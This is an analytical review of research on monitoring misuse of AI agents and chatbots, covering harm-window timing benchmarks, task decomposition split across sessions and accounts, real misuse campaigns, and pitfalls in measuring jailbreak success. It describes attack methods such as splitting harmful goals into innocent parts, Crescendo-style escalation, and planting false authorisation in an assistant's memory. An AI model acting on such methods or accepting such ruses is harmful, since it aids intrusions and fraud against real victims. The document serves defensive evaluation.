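The closure point suits harm that consists of giving someone information. An agent can do the harm itself by sending messages, moving money or logging in to accounts, so the right moment to stop it depends on what it is about to do. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines and tests a timing standard for agents.

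Pramod and colleagues build on DecomposedHarm, a dataset from *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). It consists of harmful tasks for agents, each split into a series of requests that look innocent, with the results checked by people. The part they use has 582 harmful series and 583 innocent ones. The harmful series have 3 to 13 requests, with a median of 7, and each is labelled with the request at which the goal becomes achievable. In 479 of them, this is the last request.

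Chen, Joshi and colleagues also proposed a sequential monitor. After each request, a language model reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that together they serve a harmful purpose. The monitor stops the run once this probability crosses a threshold. Small models with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning did better than reasoning models that cost far more. (The GPT-5.2 monitor that read only the user's messages in the TurnGate comparison was a version of this design.)

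DecomposedHarm gives full credit for any flag at or before the marked request, even a flag on the first request of a harmful series. Only the innocent series therefore count against a monitor that flags every series at its first request.

The sequential monitor needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tried a classical rule called CUSUM, which keeps a running total of evidence much like SafeDream's. Statisticians have proved that CUSUM minimises the worst-case delay in detecting a change for a given limit on false alarms, at least when that limit is very strict. The proof assumes that the evidence tends to fall in innocent conversations and to rise once an attack begins.

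In their tests on open models, the rule flagged only 12.1% of successful jailbreaks. When every turn looks harmless, the total doesn't rise, so even an optimal stopping rule has no signal to act on. However, this version scored each turn separately, while the original monitor judges all the requests together, so the result is better evidence of a weakness in the stopping rule than in the original design.

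### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues replace the single right moment with an interval, the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the harmful goal. Three points in the run define it:

- E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful.
- O is the first message in which it commits to the user's final goal.
- X is the first action it takes at or after O, which normally carries out the goal.

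The window is W = [E, X]. A monitor gives each message a suspicion score and raises its first flag, at message f, when the score reaches a threshold θ. The aim is to choose the monitor and threshold that

maximise P(f is in W | harmful run), subject to P(any flag | innocent run) ≤ 0.10.

In the main example, the user gives an agent a series of requests that together amount to stealing a company's financial data. The run has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71.

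| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says it will look up the company's staff portal | Too early |
| 14 | Drafts a phishing email | Too early |
| 25 | Commits to sending it to staff | In time: the window opens |
| 67 | Commits to sending the stolen data to the attacker | In time |
| 68 | Sends the data | In time: the window closes |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Too late |

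The draft at message 14 falls outside the window because an unsent email has not harmed anyone. The window also extends surprisingly late. By message 67 the agent has sent the phishing email, collected employees' passwords and used them to log in to the portal. A flag at that point protects the financial data but is too late to protect the employees, yet it gets the same credit as one at message 25.

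### Good detection and poor timing

The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. They include the DecomposedHarm series, harder versions with innocent requests mixed in, and 2,828 runs involving prompt injection, where the malicious instruction arrives through a tool such as an email reader. The language model Gemma 4 filled in the agent's replies and simulated the tools' outputs. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were language models given a prompt and three were based on ready-made safety classifiers.

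They measured ordinary detection by AUC, another name for AUROC, which here is the chance that a random harmful run scores higher than a random innocent one. These are the results on split-up requests, with Gemma 4 as the monitor:

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful runs flagged | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
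| The purpose of all the tasks, with full history | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| The agent's latest action, with full history | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Suspicious quotations picked from the history | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 38% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. It flagged nearly every harmful run, but even at the best threshold, only a sixth of its first flags fell inside the window. For the monitor with the best timing in the table, the share was only half.

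The last column is more realistic because the researchers set the threshold on separate innocent runs. For the column before it, they chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the test data itself, which an operator could not do. With the threshold from the innocent runs, the monitor that judges the latest action did worse than the one that ignores the history, and the first monitor's false-positive rate was 13%, above the limit. With Qwen3.6 as the monitor, the first method stayed slightly ahead, at 40% against 36%. Judging actions instead of the overall purpose clearly improves timing, but the benefit of adding the history is less certain.

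Almost all the badly timed flags were early. At the thresholds set beforehand, at most about 3% of harmful runs had a late first flag, and the monitor that judges overall purpose flagged 89% of harmful runs too early.

Pramod and colleagues also tested nine of the sequential monitor's own prompts on Gemma 4, and these did poorly too. Four, all with worked examples, gave the highest possible score to more than a tenth of innocent runs, so no threshold could meet the limit. The other five placed between 6% and 26% of first flags in the window. Mixing innocent requests into the harmful series made little difference to any of the monitors.

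Many of the early flags look less like errors when read individually. Of the 21 that the researchers read, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for someone's credentials, and flags on preparation count as early by definition. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was probably late, and only one was a plain mistake.

The monitor that judges overall purpose also tends to flag the user's request one message before the agent agrees to it. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its timing score rose from 17% to 41%. An operator might well prefer the earlier flag, since it would stop the agent before the agent committed to anything. The timing scores therefore understate how useful these monitors would be, but they do show that a high AUC is little help in predicting when a monitor will flag a conversation.

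The researchers also tested whether the monitors recognise when the agent refuses. They copied harmful runs up to the first harmful commitment and replaced that commitment with a refusal. On most models, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these runs because of something earlier in the conversation. The monitor that judges overall purpose usually gave the refusal itself a high score, averaging 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on most models. It apparently treats a refusal that mentions fraud as confirmation that the tasks are fraudulent. Flagging the refusal is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to stop harmful actions, but it could be useful to someone who reviews accounts for repeated attempts.

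Timing was much easier with prompt injection, where the agent typically follows the malicious instruction immediately and the window is usually two messages long. The monitor that judges the latest action using the full history raised 95% of its first flags inside the window. The monitor that judges overall purpose had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance, because the malicious instruction is also present in runs where the agent ignores it.

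A 10% limit on false alarms is also very loose for a real service, because it would allow one innocent run in ten to be interrupted. At a 2% limit, five of the six pairings of the three main monitors with the two kinds of attack had no usable threshold on Gemma 4.

### Two meanings of "in time"

TurnGate's standard identifies the point at which the user would have enough to do harm, while the harm window opens when the agent starts doing it. The same event can meet one standard and not the other. A chatbot that writes a convincing phishing email may have given a criminal everything they need, so the draft could be the closure point. For an agent that will also send the email, the draft comes before the harm window opens.

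TurnGate's training can give partial credit for a flag raised slightly too early, while the harm window gives none. For the monitors that Pramod and colleagues checked, starting the window four messages earlier would have raised timing scores by 14 to 27 percentage points.

The right standard, like the harm from a false alarm, depends on what happens after a flag. Waiting for the closure point makes sense if the system ends the conversation. If it only asks a person to review the conversation, an early flag takes some of the reviewer's time but leaves more opportunity to prevent the damage. Shen and colleagues suggest that a later version could remove part of a reply, offer a safe alternative or ask a question instead of blocking, which would also make early interventions less disruptive.

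### Who decides which moment was right

Under either standard, someone has to mark the correct moment in thousands of conversations. To mark the closure point, that person has to know the attacker's goal and enough chemistry or computer security to judge when the attacker had enough information to achieve it. That point also depends on the attacker, since an experienced chemist needs less help than a beginner.

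In both projects, language models did most of the labelling. For MTID, the attack program's judge marked the closure point, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked that the conversation was sufficient at that turn. The researchers verified that it was insufficient one turn earlier. They resolved the disagreements but don't report how many there were, and they call the labels estimates.

For the harm window, Pramod and colleagues used DecomposedHarm's existing marks for the commitment to the final goal, though they found these were late in about 17% of runs. Claude Opus 5 then marked the first harmful commitment without being told the goal or the existing mark. When separate instances of Claude labelled 40 runs twice, they chose the same message in 37. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude on 27 of the 40. The two models mostly disagreed about whether an action was harmful, so clearer rules about what counts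 as harm might help more than closer reading.

Human experts have similar difficulty in mental health. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, asked licensed psychologists to mark where simulated mental-health chats first showed a risk of self-harm or violence. In 426 conversations that more than one psychologist considered unsafe, they chose the same turn in 61.3% of cases, were one turn apart in 13.4%, and were further apart in 25.4%. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, also reports lower agreement on conversations than on single exchanges, probably because it is unclear when the risk emerges.

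If experts on jailbreaks agree about as often as these psychologists, a monitor that picked the labelled turn every time would mostly reproduce one labeller's preferences. TurnGate's 41.4% is best compared with a realistic maximum well below 100%. Using a window of turns reduces this problem, because a disagreement of a turn or two matters only near the window's edges, but someone still has to decide where those edges are.

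## Harmful projects split across conversations and accounts

Even a monitor with perfect timing can miss a harmful project if the user asks for each part in a new session and puts the answers together elsewhere. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fraudsters who sought remote jobs under false identities. They used language models at each step of the recruitment process, including to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, and honest applicants make the same requests.

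In a project like this, no session reaches a closure point, because none contains enough to achieve the goal. A monitor limited to one session at a time could judge every session correctly and never block anything.

Linking sessions can provide evidence of malice that no single session contains. Suppose that 1% of innocent users ask question A and 1% ask question B, independently, so that 0.01% ask both. Suppose also that 1% of malicious users ask both and the rest ask neither. Each question is equally common in the two groups, so neither question alone changes the odds that a user is malicious. But asking both is 100 times as common among malicious users as among innocent ones. If 1 user in 1,000 is malicious, someone who asks both questions has about a 9% chance of being malicious.

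These invented numbers overstate how well the method works, because innocent people who ask one of the questions tend to ask the other too. A virologist who asks A probably works on problems that also involve B. If half of the innocent people who ask A also ask B, the pair is only twice as common among malicious users, and the chance that someone who asks both is malicious falls to about 0.2%. Linking sessions therefore helps most when an honest person would have little reason to combine the parts, and least within a profession that needs all of them.

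### What linking sessions takes

To judge sessions together, a company needs:

1. An identity that persists, such as an account, a payment method or an employer, to establish which sessions belong together.
2. A stored history, either as full text or as summaries.
3. A way to score what the parts add up to, and not only how alarming each one is.
4. People to review the result, since the deciding evidence may lie outside the chats.

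Summaries take less storage than full text and are less intrusive, but they can lose important details. Question A may look unimportant until the same person asks question B, so a summary written in between may leave out question A. Scoring has a similar problem because a busy user's history is too long for a model to reread at every turn, so the system has to select which parts the model reads.

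### Testing defences that remember each user

Brown and colleagues built a benchmark to measure both how much an attacker gains by splitting a task and how well a defence can detect it. Their attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with them. The weak model splits the task into innocent-looking parts, the strong model answers them, and the weak model assembles the result. The attacker's gain is

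Δ = r(attack) − r(weak)

where r(attack) is the share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model's help and r(weak) is the share that the weak model completes alone.

The tasks have to be harmful enough for a safety-trained model to refuse and too hard for the weak model, because otherwise the attacker gains nothing. Strong models without such safeguards also have to agree on an answer. Of 4,800 generated candidates, only 50 biology questions met all the conditions. The table shows the share of these questions each method answered correctly, with up to twelve calls to the strong model per question.

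| Strong model | Asked directly | Best single-turn jailbreak | Crescendo | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

Splitting worked far better than any jailbreak against GPT-5, which refused nearly all of the questions but answered 48.3% of the parts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often answered when asked directly, it did slightly worse than the jailbreaks. Better refusal training may therefore make splitting more attractive to attackers. (The questions are multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. The gains on cybersecurity questions were smaller.)

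The parts of a split task are also harder to detect than jailbreaks. On single prompts, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.71 for jailbreaks and 0.60 for the parts, where 0.5 is chance. After training on examples of these attacks, it reached 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for the parts.

The researchers then tried judging users instead of individual prompts. A simple defence checks a user's last few dozen prompts, but an attacker can push the harmful ones out of that window by asking many harmless questions. Their alternative keeps the prompts that a classifier rated most harmful across the user's whole history, up to a limit of 30. A language model assesses these prompts together, and if it classifies the user as harmful, the system refuses further requests. With Llama-3-70B assessing the prompts, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the trained version of Llama Guard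 3, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends heavily on how well the model can combine the evidence.

Innocent questions still helped the attacker. When they made up most of the history, the false-positive rate rose significantly for every classifier tested.

A list of someone's most suspicious prompts also tends to look worse the more they use the service. Suppose 1% of innocent prompts look as bad as an attacker's. Someone who has sent 100 prompts will have about one of these on the list, while someone who has sent 3,000 will have enough to fill it. Dividing by the total number of prompts would fix this but let attackers dilute their scores again. The simulated users had at most 400 prompts each, far fewer than a heavy user of a coding assistant might send.

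An AUROC of 0.86 is too low to justify closing accounts automatically. If the scores of harmful and innocent users followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent users would catch about 21% of harmful ones. With 1 harmful user in 1,000, only about 2% of the flagged users would be harmful. A score like this could help investigators decide where to look first, but they would need other evidence before acting.

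### How companies have noticed real campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Their software kept track of the whole attack and divided each intrusion into technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. Claude carried out these tasks without the malicious context, and each looked legitimate in isolation. The attackers also claimed to work for security companies.

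The sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at several per second, which no human tester could do by hand. After detection, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. Its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data. Detection came too late for the organisations that the group had already breached. A slower campaign would also lack the volume of requests that helped to expose this one.

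Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a later collection of cases, describes investigations that began with clues from different sources. One began when a classifier blocked a single request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. In another case, a tip from OpenAI about people who had returned to its service led investigators to a political campaign in Kenya. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, exposed a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

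Some projects would have looked harmless even to someone who read each conversation in full. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play product, and Anthropic reports that no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. Most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks, which resell access and hide where it comes from. Companies can often detect these networks from signs of account abuse, whatever the conversations contain.

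OpenAI has also relied on evidence from outside its service. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In OpenAI's *Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025), several accounts appeared to belong to one operator, and investigators linked them to criminal groups through posts in a Telegram channel. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT for routine tasks such as extracting usernames and formatting worksheets. The formatting requests alone would have given a monitor no reason to flag the accounts, but the same accounts also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, which revealed how their influence operation worked.

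Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise draws on what it knows about government-backed groups. It found a suspected Chinese actor using Gemini at several stages of an intrusion, from studying the targets to removing their data. Knowing a group's habits can make the purpose of a series of ordinary technical questions clear, but it helps little against a new actor.

These cases show that account-level investigation can find split projects, but not how often it misses them. Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigations to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed. The published case studies also cover the most notable and novel cases rather than a sample of ordinary misuse.

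### What attackers' own logs show

Logs from attackers' machines can include misuse that AI companies failed to stop. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini record prompts on the computer where they run. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, analyses such logs. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had accidentally exposed them online.

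Cisco Talos describes the collection as "a significant corpus" but gives no total, only session counts for single cases, which range from 2 to 64. It found no sophisticated attempts to trick the models, and reports that most of the time the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. It also lists splitting tasks across sessions and files as effective, but gives no rate for either method.

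The clearest example of splitting is a toolkit called Hephaestus, which could run an intrusion without human help. It had more than a dozen agents with different roles, and 15 written procedures that each covered one stage of the intrusion. No agent had the whole objective. Talos found that the operators had broken into several systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and found little or no sign that a model had refused.

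Another operator's 64 sessions show how checking each session separately weakens a safeguard. In one session, the model refused to attack a website without written authorisation, but in others it accepted a short claim that the user owned the site. A safeguard with access to the earlier refusal would have had reason to question the later claims. A different operator used continuity between sessions to his advantage by storing a false statement of authorisation in the assistant's long-term memory, so that every new session began with it.

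Models sometimes refused, but some refusals came late or had little effect. One model built the basic version of a tool for overwhelming websites with traffic before it objected to the work. Another refused to probe an app for weaknesses, and the user switched to a model without safeguards.

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026) separately supports the general picture. It analyses more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server, along with evidence that the attacker had breached at least 14 companies. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* identifies the researchers as OpenAnalysis and notes that Codex refused several of the more clearly improper requests. All of the sessions came from one machine, so despite their number they are weak evidence about other attackers.

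The logs in both collections are good evidence that simple claims and split tasks have succeeded against real products, but they can't be used to estimate how often safeguards work. Both collections include only logs that people left where someone could find them, which excludes careful groups. People who gave up after an early refusal may also have left little worth collecting.

They also suggest that even a complete history may not show a user's intent. Talos had whole sessions, the resulting tools and experienced analysts, but still struggled to determine whether some users were working for a client or had invented one to persuade the model. The operator with 64 sessions kept test spreadsheets and had a report from a security company, but he also attacked shared infrastructure that he had acknowledged was not part of his target. A reviewer at an AI company would face the same uncertainty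 even with the full account history.

### Accounts that do not match people

Account-level monitoring works best when each person has one account. Anthropic reports that an operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce false political news. If the work was split evenly, a monitor that reviewed each account separately would have had about 3% of it to judge at a time.

Brown and colleagues argue that rotating accounts makes more work for attackers, who need new payment details and may have to pass identity checks, and that the switching itself can look unusual. That is true, but proxy services now do much of this work for their customers. The operator of the platform for life scientists regained access within days of a ban, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

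When people share an account, a monitor can make the opposite error and treat several people as one. Anthropic found an account through which access was resold to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them drafted a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A monitor that treated this traffic as one person's could combine questions from different customers and infer a project that didn't exist. It could also miss a real project among the other customers' requests.

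An attacker who uses stolen credentials sends requests from an innocent customer's account. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys, the codes that let software use a company's account, and rotated them so that his requests blended in with the owners' own. Closing such an account would stop the attacker but also interrupt the victim's business.

Even correctly linked accounts can be hard to judge as a group. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a group developing software for attack drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. A score averaged over all nine would have made the group look mostly harmless. Treating every linked account as suspect would have worked in this case, but in others it could implicate a colleague who shared an office or a payment card.

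### The privacy objection and the developers' reply

A company can find the few people who split up harmful projects only by keeping and analysing the conversations of many who don't. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and a history of such questions can be far more revealing than any one of them. A thief or a court could obtain that history. Some people may stop asking legitimate questions if they expect the company to profile them. Those it wrongly suspects may never learn which combination of questions made it suspicious.

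Anthropic replies, about biology in particular, that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. It concludes that safe access requires information about accounts and institutions, as well as "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention". Its experience supports the part about data retention. The platform for life scientists used a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic kept no record of the content, which helped to hide what the platform's customers were doing. Without a record, investigators can't go back to an earlier question when its significance becomes clear later.

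But the argument justifies keeping some data about some users, not every conversation indefinitely. A company could require retention only for its most dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic generally does for members of its verification programme. It could also delete ordinary histories after a short period and keep only the prompts flagged by a classifier. The benchmark's list of 30 prompts resembles this second design, which may miss a well-split project because none of its prompts would be flagged.

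Another option is to look for patterns across users without judging each one. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024) groups millions of conversation snippets to reveal coordinated abuse. An analyst can see that hundreds of conversations follow one template without reading any one person's history. But someone eventually has to trace the pattern back to the people behind it to close their accounts. Clio is also better suited to detecting an operation that repeats itself than one person who asks six different questions.

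Most of the people investigators examine may be innocent. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the scientists in its published biology cases, saying it did not claim they intended harm and that naming them could put them at risk of harm. It still banned their accounts, at least some of them for using Claude from a country where it is not available.

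Investigations can also involve people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. One customer, an engineer who thought he was using Moonshot's model, sent messages containing internal code and working passwords from several companies. Anthropic's report includes his case as an anonymous example. Anthropic did not seek out this data, but a system that stores and searches conversations will hold such material whenever other people's traffic passes through it.

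### What no single provider can observe

A company's records cover only its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported a growing number of actors who appeared to use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform and not always limited to one AI model. If someone asks question A on ChatGPT and question B on Claude, each company sees only one question, which in the earlier example is no evidence of harmful intent.

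Companies can share what they learn, as the tip about Kenya shows, but they usually share information about an operation that one of them has already identified. Finding the pair of questions would mean comparing the histories of users whom nobody yet suspects, which would extend the loss of privacy from one company's users to every company's users. It would also require matching a user's accounts across services, and an attacker can easily sign up with two email addresses.

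Models that people run on their own computers leave no record with any provider. In the attack that Brown and colleagues tested, a weak model run this way receives the harmful goal in plain words, splits it into innocent-looking questions for a strong model, and later assembles the answers. No company can monitor the splitting and assembly, the two steps that would reveal the purpose most clearly, and the strong model's provider receives only the questions.

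## Measuring whether a defence works

Every attack success rate (ASR) depends on how the test was set up as well as on the defence. Testers choose the harmful goals, the number of turns and retries allowed, the model that writes the attacks, and who judges the answers. Any of these choices can change the ASR as much as a good defence would. For example, Brown and colleagues let each attack call the protected model up to twelve times per question. A limit of one call or a hundred would have produced different success rates for the same models and safeguards.

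### What one number depends on

Attack success rates vary widely by subject. In Cisco's tests of 15 closed models, Conley and Chang found that 3.7% of multi-turn attacks about bomb threats succeeded, compared with 61.3% of those about murder. A test set with more bomb threats and fewer murders would make the same models look safer. Test sets also repeat goals. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the meanings of the goals in four earlier multi-turn sets and found that at most 76% of the goals in any set were distinct. A model's weakness on a repeated goal is counted each time the goal appears.

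How strong a defence appears also depends on the attacking model, partly because safety training makes some models refuse to write attacks. A team that tests with such a model will overrate its defence. In a test that Song and colleagues ran with Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the attacking model was only given instructions, and 25% of the time after it was fine-tuned.

Allowing retries can greatly increase the measured attack success rate. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 65% for ten attempts. Two teams could therefore test the same defence with the same attack and report 10% and 65% if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten.

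Real attempts are not independent, because some goals are harder than others. If an attack always succeeded on one goal in ten and never on the rest, the ASR would be 10% however often the attacker tried. Song and colleagues' measurements fall between these extremes. Here are three of them, with Llama Guard as the judge:

| Test set and model attacked | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten attempts, if independent |
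|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench on DeepSeek-R1-7B | 10.0% | 31.0% | 65% |
| RED QUEEN on Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0% | 33.6% | 52% |
| CoSafe on GPT-4.1-mini | 1.9% | 4.4% | 17% |

Allowing ten attempts more than doubled the attack success rate (ASR) in one case and raised it nearly fivefold in another. No formula converts the ASR for one number of attempts into the ASR for another, so testers have to measure each separately.

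### Separating an attack from its budget

*MT-JailBench*, published in May 2026, shows how much of a published attack success rate can come from the test conditions. It rebuilds five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts. One part sets the overall strategy, one writes the messages, one rewrites failed messages, and one decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop. The fifth part is the judge.

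They ran the attacks on 159 goals from HarmBench under two budgets. The generous budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model. The limited one was the same for all five attacks: ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. The developers also replaced each attack's own judge with a stricter rule, under which three judges had to agree that the attack had succeeded. These are the ASRs against GPT-5:

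| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Under its original conditions, Chain of Attack looks more than three times as effective as Crescendo. Under equal conditions, Crescendo overtakes it and rises from last place to second. Crescendo came first on the other three models tested. Foot-in-the-Door's larger budget made little difference to its score, most of which came from a lenient judge, while X-Teaming depended more on the budget.

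The figures in the last column are probably too low. If each judge recognised 90% of the harmful answers and their mistakes were independent, all three would recognise only 73% of them. The column is better for comparing attacks than for estimating how often GPT-5 gives harmful answers.

With the budget and judge fixed, the developers started from Crescendo and swapped in parts from the other attacks one at a time. The part that writes the messages made the largest difference, while the parts for rewriting failures and managing retries made a moderate difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the model's last reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. The developers suggest that this may explain why Crescendo and X-Teaming did best. But this compares only two attacks with three, and the parts were tested only inside Crescendo, so one that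 did badly there might do well in another attack.

One fixed attack strategy, run repeatedly with some randomness in the wording, eventually did about as well as a pool of different strategies, and most of its successes came within the first few runs. A developer may therefore learn more about a defence by running one good attack many times than by testing a long list of named strategies.

### Who decides that an answer was harmful

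Most tests use a language model as the judge, because people are slow and expensive. Song and colleagues checked two such judges against human verdicts on a sample of answers from five models. They report simple agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the judge and the humans agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labels an answer "harmful". A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

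| Model whose answers were judged | Llama Guard: agreement | Llama Guard: κ | GPT judge: agreement | GPT judge: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 77.2% | 0.15 | 13.4% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 0.12 | 14.1% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 0.83 | 45.6% | 0.15 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 77.9% | 0.53 | 88.6% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.2% | 0.34 | 91.3% | 0.54 |

Llama Guard's 79.2% on Qwen3-8B was only slightly above the roughly 76% expected by chance. The GPT judge did better than Llama Guard on the Gemini and GPT models but was close to useless on DeepSeek and Qwen. A judge validated on one model's answers may therefore be unreliable on another model's, or on the same model's answers after a defence has changed their style.

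The errors don't all go in one direction, so there is no simple correction. On the MultiBreak attacks against DeepSeek, the ASR was 83.3% with Llama Guard and 26.6% with the GPT judge. On CoSafe against GPT-4.1-mini, it was 1.9% with Llama Guard and 55.2% with the GPT judge. Agreement between judges also varies by subject. Qwen3Guard, a newer classifier, agreed with the GPT judge on 91% of cases about financial crime but only 22% of those about unlicensed legal advice.

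Even with a single judge, the ASR depends on which scores count as a success. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) replayed human-written multi-turn jailbreaks and had a judge score the answers from 0 to 1. They counted 0.25 or more as a success because this threshold best matched the verdicts of two human experts. GPT-4o's ASR was 71.5% at that threshold, but only 39.3% of its answers scored a full 1. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 67.0% and 16.0%. Both thresholds are defensible, since a partial answer may or may not be enough to do harm.

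Allowing more retries also requires a more accurate judge, because each harmless answer is another chance for a false alarm. Llama Guard wrongly labelled 2.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's harmless answers as harmful. If the model gave ten harmless answers per goal and the errors were independent, the attack would appear to succeed on about 22% of goals.

### Whether several turns are special

A multi-turn attack gives the attacker more chances and more replies to learn from than a single prompt does. Researchers disagree about whether spreading a request over several turns helps the attacker in any other way.

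Song and colleagues argue that spreading an attack over several turns makes it more likely to succeed. They compared their conversations, which have two to six turns, with single prompts that pursued the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single prompts were weakest, six-turn conversations raised the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 44.8 percentage points. But the researchers had kept only conversations that had succeeded in earlier tests, and a different program wrote the single prompts. The gap may partly reflect the removal of failed conversations and the use of a better program to write them.

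Ha and colleagues found that single prompts could match conversations. They condensed each of 537 human jailbreak conversations into one message and tested these on four models. Their largest reported gain, 17.5 points, compares the best of three condensed versions with one run of the original. Individually, the condensed versions did better than the originals on Mistral-7B, worse on Llama-3-70B, and had mixed results on two OpenAI models.

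An attacker doesn't always need several turns to deliver an attack, even if it took several turns to find. People worked out these attacks by talking to a model and adapting to its replies, and the condensed message contains what they learned. A monitor tuned to slow escalation could therefore miss the same attack when it arrives all at once.

Multi-turn attacks might also succeed more often simply because they include more attempts. If a single prompt works 5% of the time, at least one of ten independent tries will succeed about 40% of the time, so a ten-turn attack with a 40% ASR would be no better than repeating the prompt. The repetition experiment by Li and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because every repetition came in the same conversation, after earlier refusals. A fair test would start a new conversation for each single-turn attempt and allow the single-turn and multi-turn attackers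 the same number of messages.

Brown and colleagues came close to this by giving every method the same twelve calls. The best single-turn jailbreak beat Crescendo on all four models, though by only about 3 points on two of them. Picking the best of several single-turn methods favours single-turn attacks, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the view that multi-turn attacks are stronger in general.

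The safest conclusion is that testers need both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports that prompts with identical content could succeed or fail depending on the input's structure, and that protection against either kind of attack did not guarantee protection against the other. Amazon's Nova models, for example, resisted Cisco's multi-turn attacks better than its single prompts.

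### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Many researchers test a defence on a published collection of attacks. This takes little work and is repeatable, but the attacks stay the same even when the defence changes. Developers may also have trained the defence on similar attacks. TRACE, for example, was trained on attacks similar to five of the seven used to test it.

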